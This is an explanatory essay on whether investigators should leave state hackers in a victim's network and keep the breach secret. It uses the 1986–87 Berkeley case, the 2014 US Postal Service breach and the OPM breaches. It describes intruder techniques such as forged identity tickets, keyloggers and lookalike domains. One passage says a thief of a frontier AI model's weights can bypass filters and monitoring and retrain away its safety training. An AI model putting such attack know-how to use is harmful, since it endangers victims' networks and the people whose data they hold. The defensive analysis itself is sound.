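# Leaving State Hackers Undisturbed and Their Victims Quiet: The Counterintelligence Case and Its Cost When an AI Model Is Stolen

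## Why investigators sometimes leave an intruder in place

A state intruder is a hacker or group working for a government that has gained unauthorised access to a computer network. Most are after information, which they copy out of the network, a step called exfiltration. The usual response is eviction, which means removing the intruder and closing every way back in, ideally all at once. But investigators, who may be police officers, intelligence services or the victim's own security staff, sometimes ask the victim to leave the intruder alone for weeks or months and to tell nobody.

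Investigators' reasons for leaving an intruder in place come from counterintelligence, the work of detecting, understanding and frustrating another state's spying. Long before computer networks existed, spy-catchers followed known spies instead of expelling them, because a spy under observation may lead to others, while an expelled spy is replaced by one they have yet to find. On a network, the intruder goes on working while the investigators watch, and much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision, such as employees whose records the victim holds or other organisations that the same group is attacking.

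### Access and secrecy are separate decisions

When investigators ask a victim to wait, they usually ask it both to leave the intruder's access open and to keep the breach secret. People often discuss these requests as a single choice, although they have different reasons behind them and harm different people.

Leaving the intruder's access open lets them take more data and move on to other machines, which harms the victim first and then anyone the intruder can reach from there. While the intrusion stays secret, people whose data the intruder has copied do not know to protect themselves, and other organisations cannot search their own networks for the indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as file names and server addresses) that would help them recognise the same intruder.

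Leaving an intruder in place nearly always requires keeping the breach secret, because a public announcement would alert the intruder. An organisation can also stay silent after evicting the intruder, but anyone who wants the silence to continue then needs a new argument for it. As a middle course between secrecy and public disclosure, the victim or the investigators can confidentially warn selected people who can act on the breach. This preserves most of the secrecy, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

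### Why leave the access open

Investigators learn more from a live intruder than from the traces of one who has left. A capable group changes its servers between campaigns and may use different ones against different targets, so a list of their addresses soon goes out of date. The group's ways of getting in, moving between machines and hiding among ordinary administrative tools last longer. For this reason, the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for civilian federal agencies, tell defenders to rely on patterns of behaviour where they can. Defenders need time to observe those patterns. If the intruder is using the network as a stepping stone, the outgoing connections also show which other organisations are under attack, often before anyone there has noticed.

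A second reason is that evicting an intruder too early can fail. The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States explained how in a joint advisory, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020; released in the United States as AA20-245A, CISA, 2020). Suppose a victim resets the passwords it knows the intruder has stolen. The intruder probably holds others, and may control the central directory that the network uses to check its users' identities. He can then log in with a different password, create a new account, or forge the digital tickets that machines accept as proof of identity. To stop the forging, administrators must reset the password of the account that signs the tickets twice, because the system also stores that account's previous password. A victim who misses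 one of these routes may believe that the intruder has gone and stop looking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (NIST, 2025) that a superficial search may let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is monitoring.

Prosecutors need evidence, and some traces of an intruder's activity exist only in a computer's working memory, which is lost when someone switches the machine off. CISA therefore tells agencies to copy the memory and disk of an affected machine when it needs forensic analysis, and to keep a detailed log of all the evidence they collect. This work rarely takes months, but tying the activity to a person can, because investigators may have to trace the connection back through several countries while the intruder is using it.

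Preparing a takedown also takes time. A takedown disables the servers, malware (hostile software) or hijacked devices a hacking group relies on, and it works best against all of them at once, because a group that loses half its servers will move its work to the rest. The interests of investigator and victim begin to diverge here. The victim mostly wants its network back, while the US *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes federal law enforcement's specialists as responding for the express purpose of disrupting the actors behind an incident.

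Finally, an intruder who feels safe will read what the defenders leave for him. They can steer him into a sandbox, an isolated system built to look real, and study him there. They can also plant fake documents that set off an alarm when someone opens them. The files he opens show what he was sent to find. A spy service that steals false material may act on it, or doubt the genuine material it already has.

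These purposes differ in how long they can justify waiting. Copying the evidence and finding the back doors are finite tasks, so a victim can reasonably ask when they will be finished. Mapping a group's other targets has no clear end, since another week may always reveal another victim, and deception has no clear end either.

### Why keep it secret

The main argument for secrecy is that a technical step or an announcement can tip off an intruder that he has been detected. Intruders can often read the victim's email, so CISA advises agencies to notify the users of compromised machines by telephone. It also advises against submitting samples of the intruder's malware to public analysis services. Even looking up the intruder's server from the victim's network can alert him, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partner agencies.

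An intruder who knows he has been seen may erase his tracks or switch to tools the defenders do not recognise. He may also do damage on the way out, and the five agencies give the example of triggering ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. A public announcement creates the same risks on every other network where the group is active, including those investigators are still watching. It can also prompt suspects to destroy evidence or avoid countries that would arrest them, and it gives the group time to move its servers before a takedown.

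Some of these reasons still apply after the intruder is removed, notably those that concern arrests and takedowns elsewhere. Silence also spares the victim embarrassment, so a company or agency may welcome a request for secrecy for reasons unrelated to the investigation. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is behind the silence.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

A gain/loss assessment compares what investigators would learn by continuing to watch an intruder with the harm the intruder could do in the meantime. Military planners use the term mainly for a related risk, that an operation against an adversary's network will expose a source their intelligence services are using, but the same reasoning applies to an intruder in one's own network.

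Investigators estimate what they would learn from another week of watching and whether anyone would act on it. They weigh that against what the intruder could take or break in that week, whom it would hurt, and whether anyone could repair the damage. They have to repeat the assessment because the answers change. Investigators often learn the most in the early days, but the possible loss can rise sharply within hours if the intruder reaches an important machine. Defenders can sometimes reduce the possible loss without ending the observation, for instance by quietly limiting what the intruder's stolen accounts can do.

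Analysts can put rough numbers on both the knowledge gained by watching an intruder and the harm done in the meantime. But the agency that gains the knowledge is often not the organisation that bears the harm. In 2014, for example, investigators told the US Postal Service to take no action against the intruders in its network. An investigator may describe the gain accurately and still underestimate the loss because it happens to somebody else.

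### The Berkeley hacker, 1986–87

One of the best-documented early cases began with a 75-cent deficit in a month's computer accounts at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a California research institute with few military contracts and no classified work. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had just become a computer systems manager there, was trying to explain the deficit on his second day, according to Sifton's *Hunt the hacker*. Stoll (1988) reported in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that an intruder had added a user account without a billing address, so the laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books. Soon afterwards, the National Computer Security Center wrote to say that somebody at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers.

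The staff deleted the account, but the intruder came back with system manager privileges. They then connected printers and recorders to the incoming lines. Even a user with full privileges could not see this equipment because it sat outside the computers, and within days the staff had a printout of every key the intruder pressed. They thought he was a student prankster from the nearby university. They decided to catch him in the act, so they let him in whenever he called and traced the line while he worked.

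For the next ten months they watched him use the laboratory's computers to reach others, most of them at military bases and defence contractors. He tried about 450 and entered more than 30. His methods were crude. On the roughly 220 machines that were available when he tried them, he guessed obvious account names and trivial passwords. He got into about 5 per cent of the 220, and on 2 per cent he gained a system manager's powers. Once inside, he searched for words such as "nuclear", "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme) and "norad", and then for passwords to further systems.

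The intruder regularly searched the laboratory's email for signs that anyone had noticed him, so the staff discussed him only in meetings and by telephone, and wrote a few false messages to reassure him. The laboratory, or in some cases the FBI or the military, did tell the managers of the computers under attack, in effect giving them a confidential warning. A few managers left their systems open to help with the trace, but most shut the intruder out at once. Stoll observed that it must have seemed to the intruder that almost everyone except Berkeley had detected him, although almost nobody else had.

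The laboratory also limited the damage while it watched. An alarm paged the operator when the intruder logged in, and the operator followed the session on a monitor. If the intruder started deleting files, the operator could disconnect him or disable the command. When he seemed about to enter a sensitive computer or download a sensitive file, the staff could inject noise into the line, which looked to him like an ordinary network fault.

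The trace led from a local network port to the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia. The contractor's telephone bills showed hundreds of short calls around the United States and attacks that began many months before Berkeley noticed anything. When the contractor tightened access to its modems, the intruder came in by other links, which led to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up line in another German city, which TIME's *A Bold Raid on Computer Security* identified as Hannover. The trace stopped there because his calls were too short for the technicians to find the individual telephone.

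So the laboratory baited him with invented memos about computer support for the Strategic Defense Initiative and form letters offering further documents by post from a secretary who did not exist. The staff made the files readable only by their owner and a system manager, and attached alarms. The intruder found them and read for more than an hour, long enough for technicians in Germany to finish the trace. A few months later somebody in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary asking for classified information, which suggested that the intruder had been passing on what he read. In February 1990 a West German court convicted the intruder, Markus Hess, and two associates of spying for the KGB, and gave all three suspended sentences.

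Stoll acknowledged that the choice was hard. He asked whether the laboratory, by staying open, had become a party to the attacks on others and perhaps legally responsible for the damage. He argued that locking the intruder out would hardly have cut him off from the military network, and would have left no one able to watch him. The record supports this, since the intruder had other routes in and only five of the sites he attacked contacted the laboratory to report an attempted break-in.

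He also argues that the laboratory could not have been sure of removing the intruder if it had acted at once. That is true, but it is a weaker argument for waiting, because the laboratory still could not be sure after ten months of watching and a completed trace. A guaranteed clean-up would have meant rebuilding every system, changing all passwords overnight and recertifying more than a thousand users, and the laboratory settled for partial measures and continued monitoring. The intruder had once returned to a system after almost a year and used programs he had hidden there, even though its managers had since repaired the original flaw.

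The case also shows that watching an intruder can take much longer than planned. The staff expected a short scientific exercise, but it took most of a year, without dedicated funding, and they spent part of that time looking for an agency willing to take charge. Agencies often replied, "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." Meanwhile, the intruder kept entering other people's computers.

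The known losses were modest. The intruder found little that was not already public, although it included unclassified abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. He also caused a physics experiment to lose data, and before anyone detected him he had entered a computer controlling a medical experiment, where he might have injured a patient. Much of the watchers' ability to restrain him depended on conditions that are now unusual. He was one man typing commands in sessions that mostly lasted a few minutes, so another person could read along and interfere before a file was copied out.

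Even then, noise on the line could not stop the intruder from using files he already had. He copied files of encrypted passwords to his own computer, worked through a dictionary until he found matches, and logged in with the correct passwords within a week.

### What official guidance recommends

In official guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners mainly warn against haste. They tell responders to collect logs and other evidence first, then take countermeasures that do not alert the intruder, and to consider outside help in making sure he is gone. They list blocking the intruder's servers too early as a mistake. He can easily replace them, and the defenders lose sight of him when he moves. Where a victim must avoid alerting him "for intelligence purposes", they suggest containing him by reducing the privileges of the affected accounts.

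This is mostly advice about the order of steps, and it gives little support for watching an intruder indefinitely. The same document tells organisations to patch known flaws in internet-facing machines immediately, starting with the one the intruder used, if known. CISA treats decoys and sandboxes as tools for agencies with advanced defences and the staff to run them. Its rules also limit secrecy, because a civilian federal agency must promptly report every incident to CISA, whatever its severity.

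NIST gave a sharper warning in 2012, in Revision 2 of its guide to handling security incidents. It accepted that some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox to gather evidence, provided that they consult their lawyers, but said they should not monitor him in any other way. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system against others. NIST also called delayed containment "dangerous" because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. The Berkeley operation would have broken this guidance, since the laboratory left its real computers open and knew that the intruder was using them to attack other sites.

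Revision 3, which NIST published in April 2025, keeps the sandbox and the advice to talk to the legal department first. It now says that the delay "can be dangerous", for the same two reasons. The corresponding passage omits the sentence about liability and the instruction to use no other form of monitoring. Elsewhere, the revision tells organisations to balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, and notes that every strategy involves trade-offs. The 2025 text is less discouraging to a victim who wants to watch an intruder, but it doesn't improve the victim's legal position, because NIST's guidance doesn't determine liability.

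NIST also considered in 2012 whether a victim can recover from an incident. One example it gave of an unrecoverable loss was stolen data that the attacker has posted publicly. It suggested handing such cases to a team that would work on preventing further breaches and alerting the people and organisations whose data had been stolen.

The theft of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, would be hard to undo in a similar way. Such a model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that its developer stores as computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run it. Developers use training, filters and account monitoring to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A thief who runs a copy on his own machines avoids the filters and monitoring, and can try to undo the safety training by training the model further. Evicting him from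 the developer's network does not bring the copy back, and he can use it while the developer is still keeping quiet.

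## The US Postal Service's two months of silence in 2014

Evicting an intruder cannot bring back stolen personal records either. In 2014 an intruder copied the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 800,000 current and former employees of the US Postal Service. The Postal Service received the first sign of trouble on 11 September and told its employees about the breach on 10 November, 60 days later.

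Much of what is public about those 60 days comes from Randy Miskanic, a Postal Service vice president who took charge of the response in mid-October. In *Statement of Randy S. Miskanic* (Miskanic, 2014), he told a House of Representatives subcommittee what the agency knew and when. He was defending his agency's conduct, but the dates he gave are specific enough to test that defence.

### From four servers to about a hundred machines

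The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), a federal team that helps agencies deal with intrusions, warned that four postal servers were sending unauthorised communications out of the network. The Postal Service's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported the warning on 11 September.

Over the next five days the inspector general's office alerted the Postal Service's head of information security. InformationWeek's *USPS Played Cat And Mouse With Cyber Attacker* identified him as Charles McGann. The office told him to keep the matter confidential and take no action, specifically ruling out further investigation, scanning, wiping and reinstalling machines, resetting passwords, taking systems offline and searching IP addresses. It warned that uncoordinated action would probably leave the network less secure.

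From 16 September the inspector general's agents met daily with McGann's staff and postal inspectors, the Postal Service's own police. They copied the contents of the suspect servers and attached monitoring devices. By 2 October they had found signs of the intruder on 29 more servers and in three user accounts.

On 7 October they learned that a large file had left the network. The intruder had encrypted and renamed it, so they could not tell what it contained. They examined the server that held the encrypted files, recovered fragments of a file the intruder had deleted, and by 16 October suspected that employee records had been stolen. The Postal Service then activated its plan for mass data breaches and put Miskanic in command.

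The next day, in a top secret briefing, the FBI warned the response team's leaders that removing the intruder, or telling employees or the public, could at that point drive him deeper into the network. US-CERT officials repeated the warning on 23 October. Their director thought the Postal Service was already moving very aggressively, and cautioned that attempting an eviction without enough resources could alert the intruder and make him harder to remove.

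By 28 October the investigators had rebuilt the employee data from the fragments, and on 4 November they confirmed that it had left the network. They had also found a backup file of 2.9 million customer complaints on a compromised server. The Postal Service evicted the intruders over the weekend of 8–9 November. It blocked remote access and outside email, removed the compromised machines and accounts, and began requiring a second proof of identity from administrators at login. It announced the breach on Monday, 10 November.

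Blake Farenthold, the subcommittee's chairman, told Miskanic that when he saw strange traffic from a computer at home, the first thing he did was unplug it. But unplugging the four servers would have left the intruder with most of his access, since he had penetrated about 100 machines on a network of more than 225,000. The quiet weeks were useful because his live traffic helped the investigators find other machines. Not all of their work required leaving him connected, though. They could have rebuilt a deleted file from copied disks after he had gone.

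### Why doing nothing was the instruction

The intruder could have noticed each step on the forbidden list. A scan sends test messages to many machines to learn what is running on them, and an intruder who controls one of those machines can see the messages arrive. Re-imaging a server may destroy evidence, and it also erases the intruder's malware, so the server stops contacting him. After a password reset, his next login fails. He might dismiss one of these changes as routine, but probably not all three at once.

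Taking a server offline cuts the intruder's connection. At Berkeley the staff could pass off an interruption as noise on a telephone line, but an intruder who lost four servers at once would suspect a response. Looking up or contacting his server's IP address from inside the Postal Service could leave an entry in records he controls. An administrator who logs in to a compromised machine to investigate may also expose a password that gives the intruder more access than he already has.

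These are good reasons for a freeze of a few days while investigators copy evidence and install monitoring, but weaker reasons for leaving the intruder's access unchanged for eight weeks, since defenders can sometimes restrict an account without revealing why. Miskanic's timeline lists no such restriction before the eviction weekend.

### Whether the data left before or during the watching

The public record does not show whether the intruder copied the employee file before 11 September or while investigators were watching him. Miskanic said when the theft was discovered but not when it happened. *U.S. Postal Service employee data stolen in cyberattack* (Raum, 2014) reported that, on the day of the announcement, a Postal Service spokesman said the attacks had happened in mid-September but the timing of the breach was still under investigation. In December, the U.S. Postal Service published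 a set of questions and answers for customers, *USPS Cyber Intrusion and Employee Data Compromise* (2014). The first question was how and when the breach occurred, and the answer was that the agency had "recently learned" of it.

Press accounts conflict on when the breach happened. Nextgov's *After USPS Phishing Hack, Audit Shows Postal Workers Still Click on Links* (2015) put the access to employee data in September 2014, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Feds hacked* had the breach running from January to mid-August. The Monitor's dates closely match those of the customer enquiries in the backup file, 1 January to 16 August, so the newspaper may have mistaken the period the records covered for the length of the breach. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Incident Detection and Response Capability* (2020) placed the breach in the 2014 fiscal year, which ended on 30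 September. If that refers to the copying, it rules out October, but the copying could still have happened in the nearly three weeks of September after the investigation began.

If the file left before 11 September, waiting did not cause the loss of the employees' data, but it did take away time they could have used to protect themselves. If the file left later, a broad shutdown might have prevented the theft. Disconnecting only the four flagged servers might not have, because none of them held the employee file. In either case, the investigators knew from 7 October that the intruder had removed something large, and they left him connected for another month. Miskanic described no means of stopping him from taking a second file.

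### The dispute over late notice

At the hearing on 19 November, Stephen Lynch, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that an agency should notify employees as soon as it knows that someone has compromised a file containing their Social Security numbers (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2015). Until they know, they can't protect themselves by watching their savings accounts and credit cards for fraud. Under the Postal Service's approach, he said, the agency would choose when to tell them "based on your own interests". He also saw a perverse incentive, because the Postal Service had suffered no penalty and its workers couldn't readily leave, as customers can when a company loses their data.

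Miskanic replied that in September the agency knew only of suspicious traffic on four machines. Even in mid-October it had only fragments of a file and could not tell whether they concerned one employee or 800,000. Experts had also warned that an intruder who learned of the plan to remove them might sabotage systems, which could disrupt the mail. In his written statement he added that a premature announcement would have caused confusion, and that the agency wanted credit monitoring, which alerts people to signs of identity theft, ready when employees asked for it.

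Under Lynch's own rule, the agency had to notify employees once it knew that the intruder had compromised the employee file. Officials suspected this on 16 October and confirmed it by 28 October. They could not have told employees much before then, so the disagreement is only about a delay of roughly two to four weeks.

Wanting complete facts is a poor excuse for the silence in those weeks, because the Postal Service went public without them. On 10 November it told employees that the intruder might also have reached injury claims involving "a small number of employees". The USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Service Cybersecurity Functions* (2015) later put the number of compensation records at 485,000. In the Postal Service's follow-up notice, *Cyber Intrusion Update*, the head of human resources said the agency could neither confirm nor rule out that the file of these records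 had left the network. Letters to the people in the file were due by 19 December.

The danger of alerting the intruder is a better argument for silence. Nobody can confidentially warn 800,000 people, so the only way to tell them sooner without ignoring the FBI's advice was to evict the intruder sooner. The Postal Service's own weaknesses probably slowed that work, so some of the delay may have had little to do with counterintelligence. The inspector general found that its incident team had four employees to deal with about 14 billion recorded events a month, and that some of the people its breach plan named as contacts lacked the clearance to receive secret information about an intrusion. A second audit, the USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Service Mass Data Compromise Response Plan* (2015), found that the security office lacked the forensic services and equipment to measure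 how far an intruder had got. John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggested to InformationWeek that the agency may have lacked basic preparations or been waiting for contractors.

The Postal Service said repeatedly that it had seen no evidence of misuse. That offered little reassurance in November, because employees who had not heard of the theft had no reason to connect a fraud with it. The more likely harm may also have been something other than fraud. A Washington Post report reprinted by the Portland Press Herald named Chinese government hackers as the suspects and mentioned China's apparent links to recent intrusions at the Office of Personnel Management and elsewhere. Officials declined to say who they thought was responsible, but said that the intruder did not appear interested in identity theft. The New York Times (2014) also reported signs of Chinese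 hackers but cautioned that first attributions are often wrong. James Lewis, a cyber-policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Post that China was probably collecting data on Americans for counterintelligence and recruitment. The year of credit monitoring that employees received would do little to protect them from such uses of their data.

### Who heard in confidence

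The Postal Service did give confidential warnings. On 20 October it briefed the White House cyber security director and National Security Council staff, and the director helped it find federal assistance. On 22 October and 7 November it briefed the staff of its House and Senate oversight committees. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the full House committee, argued at the hearing that because of these briefings Congress already knew the reasons for the delay, and he praised the agency's openness. Lynch, who sat on the same committee, said he had learned of the breach from the newspapers on 10 November.

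Those briefings let officials help the agency and oversee it, but nobody who heard them could act for the employees. The American Postal Workers Union (APWU) says it learned of the breach one day before the announcement, according to The National Law Review. Winston & Strawn's *USPS Settles Post-Breach Unfair Labor Relations Practices* (2015) reported that the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. The charges alleged, among other things, that the Postal Service had refused to bargain over a timeline for notifying employees. In a May 2015 settlement, the Postal Service agreed to bargain with four unions over the effects of the breach (APWU, 2015). The settlement did not decide whether the silence had been justified.

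### When former investigators thought watching should stop

The White House and the State Department had also delayed shutting out intruders that autumn, and in *Why the US Doesn't Immediately Halt Hackers During an Attack*, the journalist Aliya Sternstein asked former officials why. Tim Ryan, a former FBI agent who had overseen cybercrime cases, told her that an agency should ask whether it can reduce the risk to people and property without the intruder noticing. He compared the choice to wiretapping a drug cartel. The cartel keeps selling drugs while the police listen, and at some point the police have to stop listening and make arrests.

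Jasper Graham, who had spent 15 years at the National Security Agency, stressed that an early announcement would prompt the intruder to stop work and remove his tools, and investigators would lose the evidence. They might also miss a late stage of the attack, such as the copying of files, which could be the only stage that other agencies can detect on their own networks. Graham was confident that agencies would not risk sensitive data, since there was "no sense in giving up the crown jewels, just to run an experiment". But he had no inside knowledge of the case, and the Postal Service had already lost a file on its entire workforce.

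Sternstein called the technique a honeypot, which usually means a decoy system. But Miskanic described monitoring on the Postal Service's real machines, which is much riskier, and NIST's guidance at the time advised against it. Patrick Howard, a former security chief at the US nuclear regulator, accepted that agencies sometimes have reason not to shut intruders out immediately. He added that the risk is why "amateurs are not allowed to do it".

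By Ryan's test, the 7 October discovery should have ended the watching or brought new limits on what the intruder could do, unless the investigators had some unpublicised way to block another theft. The benefit Miskanic described, to be weighed against that risk, was a more thorough eviction. He did not report that the watching had led to an arrest or uncovered another victim. Graham thought that agencies should ask afterwards why notification took so long and whether the delay was justifiable. The inspector general's audit of the response examined the narrower question of whether the breach plan was adequate and how staff had used it.

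## The second intruder at the Office of Personnel Management

Almost six months before the Postal Service received its first warning, US-CERT alerted the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) that somebody was copying data out of its network. OPM is the US government's human resources agency, and it then also ran the background investigations that help decide who may see classified information. OPM watched the intruder for 68 days before evicting them. By then a second intruder had come in by another route. OPM didn't notice the second intruder until April 2015, by which time they had copied background-investigation data on 21.5 million people.

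The fullest account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by staff of the committee's Republican majority. The staff called the intruders Hacker X1 and Hacker X2, although each was probably a group. Federal News Network reported that, based on the malware and methods, the staff thought X1 was likely the Axiom Group and X2 likely Deep Panda. Security companies have tied both groups to China. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, would say only that the attack came from overseas.

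### The watch on X1

US-CERT alerted OPM on 20 March 2014. *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) described suspicious streams of data leaving the network between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m. OPM then worked with the FBI, the National Security Agency and others to follow X1's movements.

While looking for the background investigations, X1 copied documents about the systems that held them. A witness who worked on the response told the committee that such documents would make an attacker more familiar with the systems' design and might include account names, machine names and network addresses.

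Accounts differ on when X1 took the documents. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), X1 copied them while OPM was watching. But Chaffetz said that the attackers already had their "roadmap" by the March alert, according to Dark Reading (2016). If the timeline is right, OPM lost the documents because it watched X1 instead of evicting it, and they are the only known loss that a prompt eviction might have prevented.

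According to Krebs on Security (2016), the investigators saw X1 load keyloggers onto the workstations of several database administrators in May, and this determined the date of the eviction. A keylogger records everything a user types, including passwords. With a database administrator's password, X1 might have been able to copy the records without breaking into anything else.

OPM and the Department of Homeland Security, which ran US-CERT, quickly drew up an eviction plan called the "Big Bang". On 27 May they reset the administrative accounts, built new accounts for the users X1 had compromised and took the affected machines offline. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, later told the committee's investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone" and that he had begun to worry about leaving them in too long.

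For X1, this was a reasonable gain/loss assessment. The investigators recognised a step that sharply raised the possible loss, so they ended the monitoring. At the Postal Service that autumn, investigators waited another month after learning that a large file had left the network. The majority staff attributed the later thefts of personal records at OPM to X2.

### How X2 stayed hidden

On 7 May, 20 days before the Big Bang, X2 used genuine credentials to log in to OPM's network while posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for the agency. X2 then installed malware and created a back door, a hidden way in that does not depend on the original login.

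A login with a stolen password leaves much the same record as a login by the password's owner. The government had long required agencies to ask for a second proof of identity, such as an identity card, when users logged in remotely. However, Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012 And We Will Never* (2016) reports that 99 per cent of OPM users needed only a password. The investigators were therefore looking for an intruder among thousands of ordinary logins, and X2's first step looked like one of them.

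OPM also had few records to search. It began logging traffic in and out of the Personnel Investigations Processing System, which held the background files, only in March 2014, after learning of X1. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the new logging let OPM see more, but not enough to spot the malware X2 installed in May. Analysts with only a few weeks of logs also have little idea what normal traffic looks like.

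Knowing X1's indicators of compromise was of limited help in finding other intruders, who might use different files and addresses. According to Dark Reading, X1 and X2 used similar malware and infrastructure, so a search for X1's traces might have found X2 too, but it evidently didn't.

X2 also disguised its malware's traffic. In April 2014, while OPM was watching X1, somebody registered the web address opmsecurity.org under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. The malware later contacted this address, which an analyst skimming a list of connections could easily have taken for one of the agency's own.

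These gaps also affected the eviction, because the Big Bang dealt with the accounts and machines that investigators had connected with X1. Even if they had also changed the KeyPoint employee's password, X2 would still have had the back door.

OPM found X2 on 15 or 16 April 2015. In interviews for the House Oversight Committee (2016), OPM's security staff said the first sign was an unfamiliar certificate, a digital credential used to set up encrypted connections. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, then found that malware on two servers was contacting an outside machine. The malware's file name suggested a component of McAfee's antivirus software. OPM did not use McAfee, and Saulsbury said he was certain at that point that the file was malware.

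The agency then turned to tools from Cylance, a security company. Wagner said the tools examined the structure of files instead of matching them against known signatures, so they could find malware that nobody yet had indicators for. A company official said that when OPM installed Cylance's protection software more widely, it "lit up like a Christmas tree". Cylance's chief executive, Stuart McClure, told Dark Reading that the company found more than 2,000 pieces of malware and two Chinese groups.

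Saulsbury could recognise the false McAfee file because he knew what software the agency ran. OPM still finds it hard to establish what software runs across its whole network. In a November 2025 audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency was still developing a software inventory and, after cancelling a related project, had not finished documenting how to build and maintain one.

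### What X2 took

In early June 2014, X2 installed malware on one of KeyPoint's web servers. Later that month X2 opened a remote session to sensitive servers that supported background investigations, and by 23 June it had reached the mainframe that held the files. X2 began copying them on 3 July, according to The Cipher Brief. In October it moved to a data centre at the Department of the Interior that stored OPM's personnel records.

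| Data | When X2 copied it | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigations | July–August 2014 | 21.5 million |
| Personnel files | December 2014 | 4.2 million |
| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million |

The three groups overlapped. The people with stolen fingerprints were among the 21.5 million, and many employees were in both of the larger groups, so the total was about 22 million people. The 21.5 million consisted of 19.7 million people who had applied for a background investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and other members of their households. An earlier count of the people with stolen fingerprints was 1.1 million.

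Applicants for a security clearance have to list their relatives, friends and foreign contacts, and disclose things that a foreign spy service could use against them, such as debts, drug use and treatment for mental illness. The files could also expose CIA officers, who were not in them because the CIA ran its own background checks. Chinese officials could compare the stolen records with a list of American diplomats and look for anyone missing. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing mainly for this reason, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security.

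Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the data would remain useful to China until the people in it "age off". ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a summary of the breach from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, quotes him as adding, "There's no fixing it." OPM and its partners had watched X1 to learn about a foreign service's spying, but the United States lost far more information about its own people than it gained.

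### Whether the watching caused the loss

X2 began copying the background files 37 days after the Big Bang, so OPM did not knowingly leave it in place. Evicting X1 in March or April would probably not have stopped X2, because the KeyPoint employee's password would still have worked on 7 May unless OPM had also changed its login rules.

The date of X2's arrival is uncertain. The House Oversight Committee traced the first activity connected with the later thefts to December 2013, and Chaffetz said that both intruders were on the network by the beginning of 2014. Those dates are hard to reconcile with a first foothold on 7 May, unless the earlier activity was brief or took place at a contractor. If X2 was already inside in March, an immediate eviction would have had to remove an intruder nobody had detected.

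Watching X1 may still have helped X2 indirectly. SecurityWeek reported that the majority staff thought X2 might have used the documents X1 stole. The staff concluded that the two breaches were likely connected and possibly coordinated, because the intruders had the same target, similar methods and similar timing. This evidence is circumstantial, and groups working for the same government might share a target without sharing files. If X1 took the documents after 20 March and shared them with X2, OPM made X2's search for the mainframe easier by leaving X1 connected.

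Tucker's account is that the investigators missed X2 because they were concentrating on X1. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that they would have found X2 otherwise. They missed it for another 323 days after the Big Bang, when X1 was no longer there to distract them.

The committee's majority mostly blamed weak security. Inspectors had warned OPM since 2005 that its systems were insecure, and US-CERT had told it in 2012 that Hikit malware was running on its servers, according to The Register (2016). Chaffetz said OPM spent $7 million a year on cybersecurity, while most agencies averaged $13 million to $15 million. The majority concluded that the agency could have delayed, reduced or possibly prevented the theft if it had put basic controls in place and deployed better tools as soon as it knew what X1 was after.

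Requiring a second proof of identity is their best example. If OPM had required one for remote logins before 7 May, X2 could not have got in with the KeyPoint password alone. The measure would have helped less once X2 had a back door. OPM adopted it for remote logins in early 2015, and X2 could apparently still copy the fingerprints in late March.

The case for better tools is also fairly strong, because Cylance's software found malware quickly once OPM used it widely. Route Fifty's *Lessons from the OPM breach* (2016) quoted the majority's finding that the tools "consistently detected malicious code" in the six weeks after OPM discovered X2. But OPM would have had to install the tools and act on the results within the 57 days between X2's login and the first copying to save the background files.

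Chaffetz also thought OPM should have secured its data in March 2014 and then "pulled the plug" to protect the clearance database. Disconnecting the database would have stopped both intruders, whether or not OPM had detected them. It would presumably also have interrupted background investigations across the government, and Chaffetz did not say how long an interruption would have been acceptable.

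A known weakness was not necessarily a cause of the breach. Shostack + Friends (2015), a security blog, cautioned while the facts were still emerging that fixing a particular failing found by the auditors might have stopped the attack, or the attacker might have worked around it. The majority's argument about passwords is less open to this objection than its broader complaints about OPM's management, because it concerns a step X2 is known to have taken.

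The committee's Democrats did not support the majority's report. Elijah Cummings, their senior member, said it neglected the role of contractors. X2 had used a contractor's credentials, and intruders had stolen information about federal employees from private companies as well as from OPM. Cummings also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer until she resigned in February 2016. House Oversight Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) said that tools she had introduced found the intrusion, and objected that Chaffetz had demanded her resignation before the investigation began.

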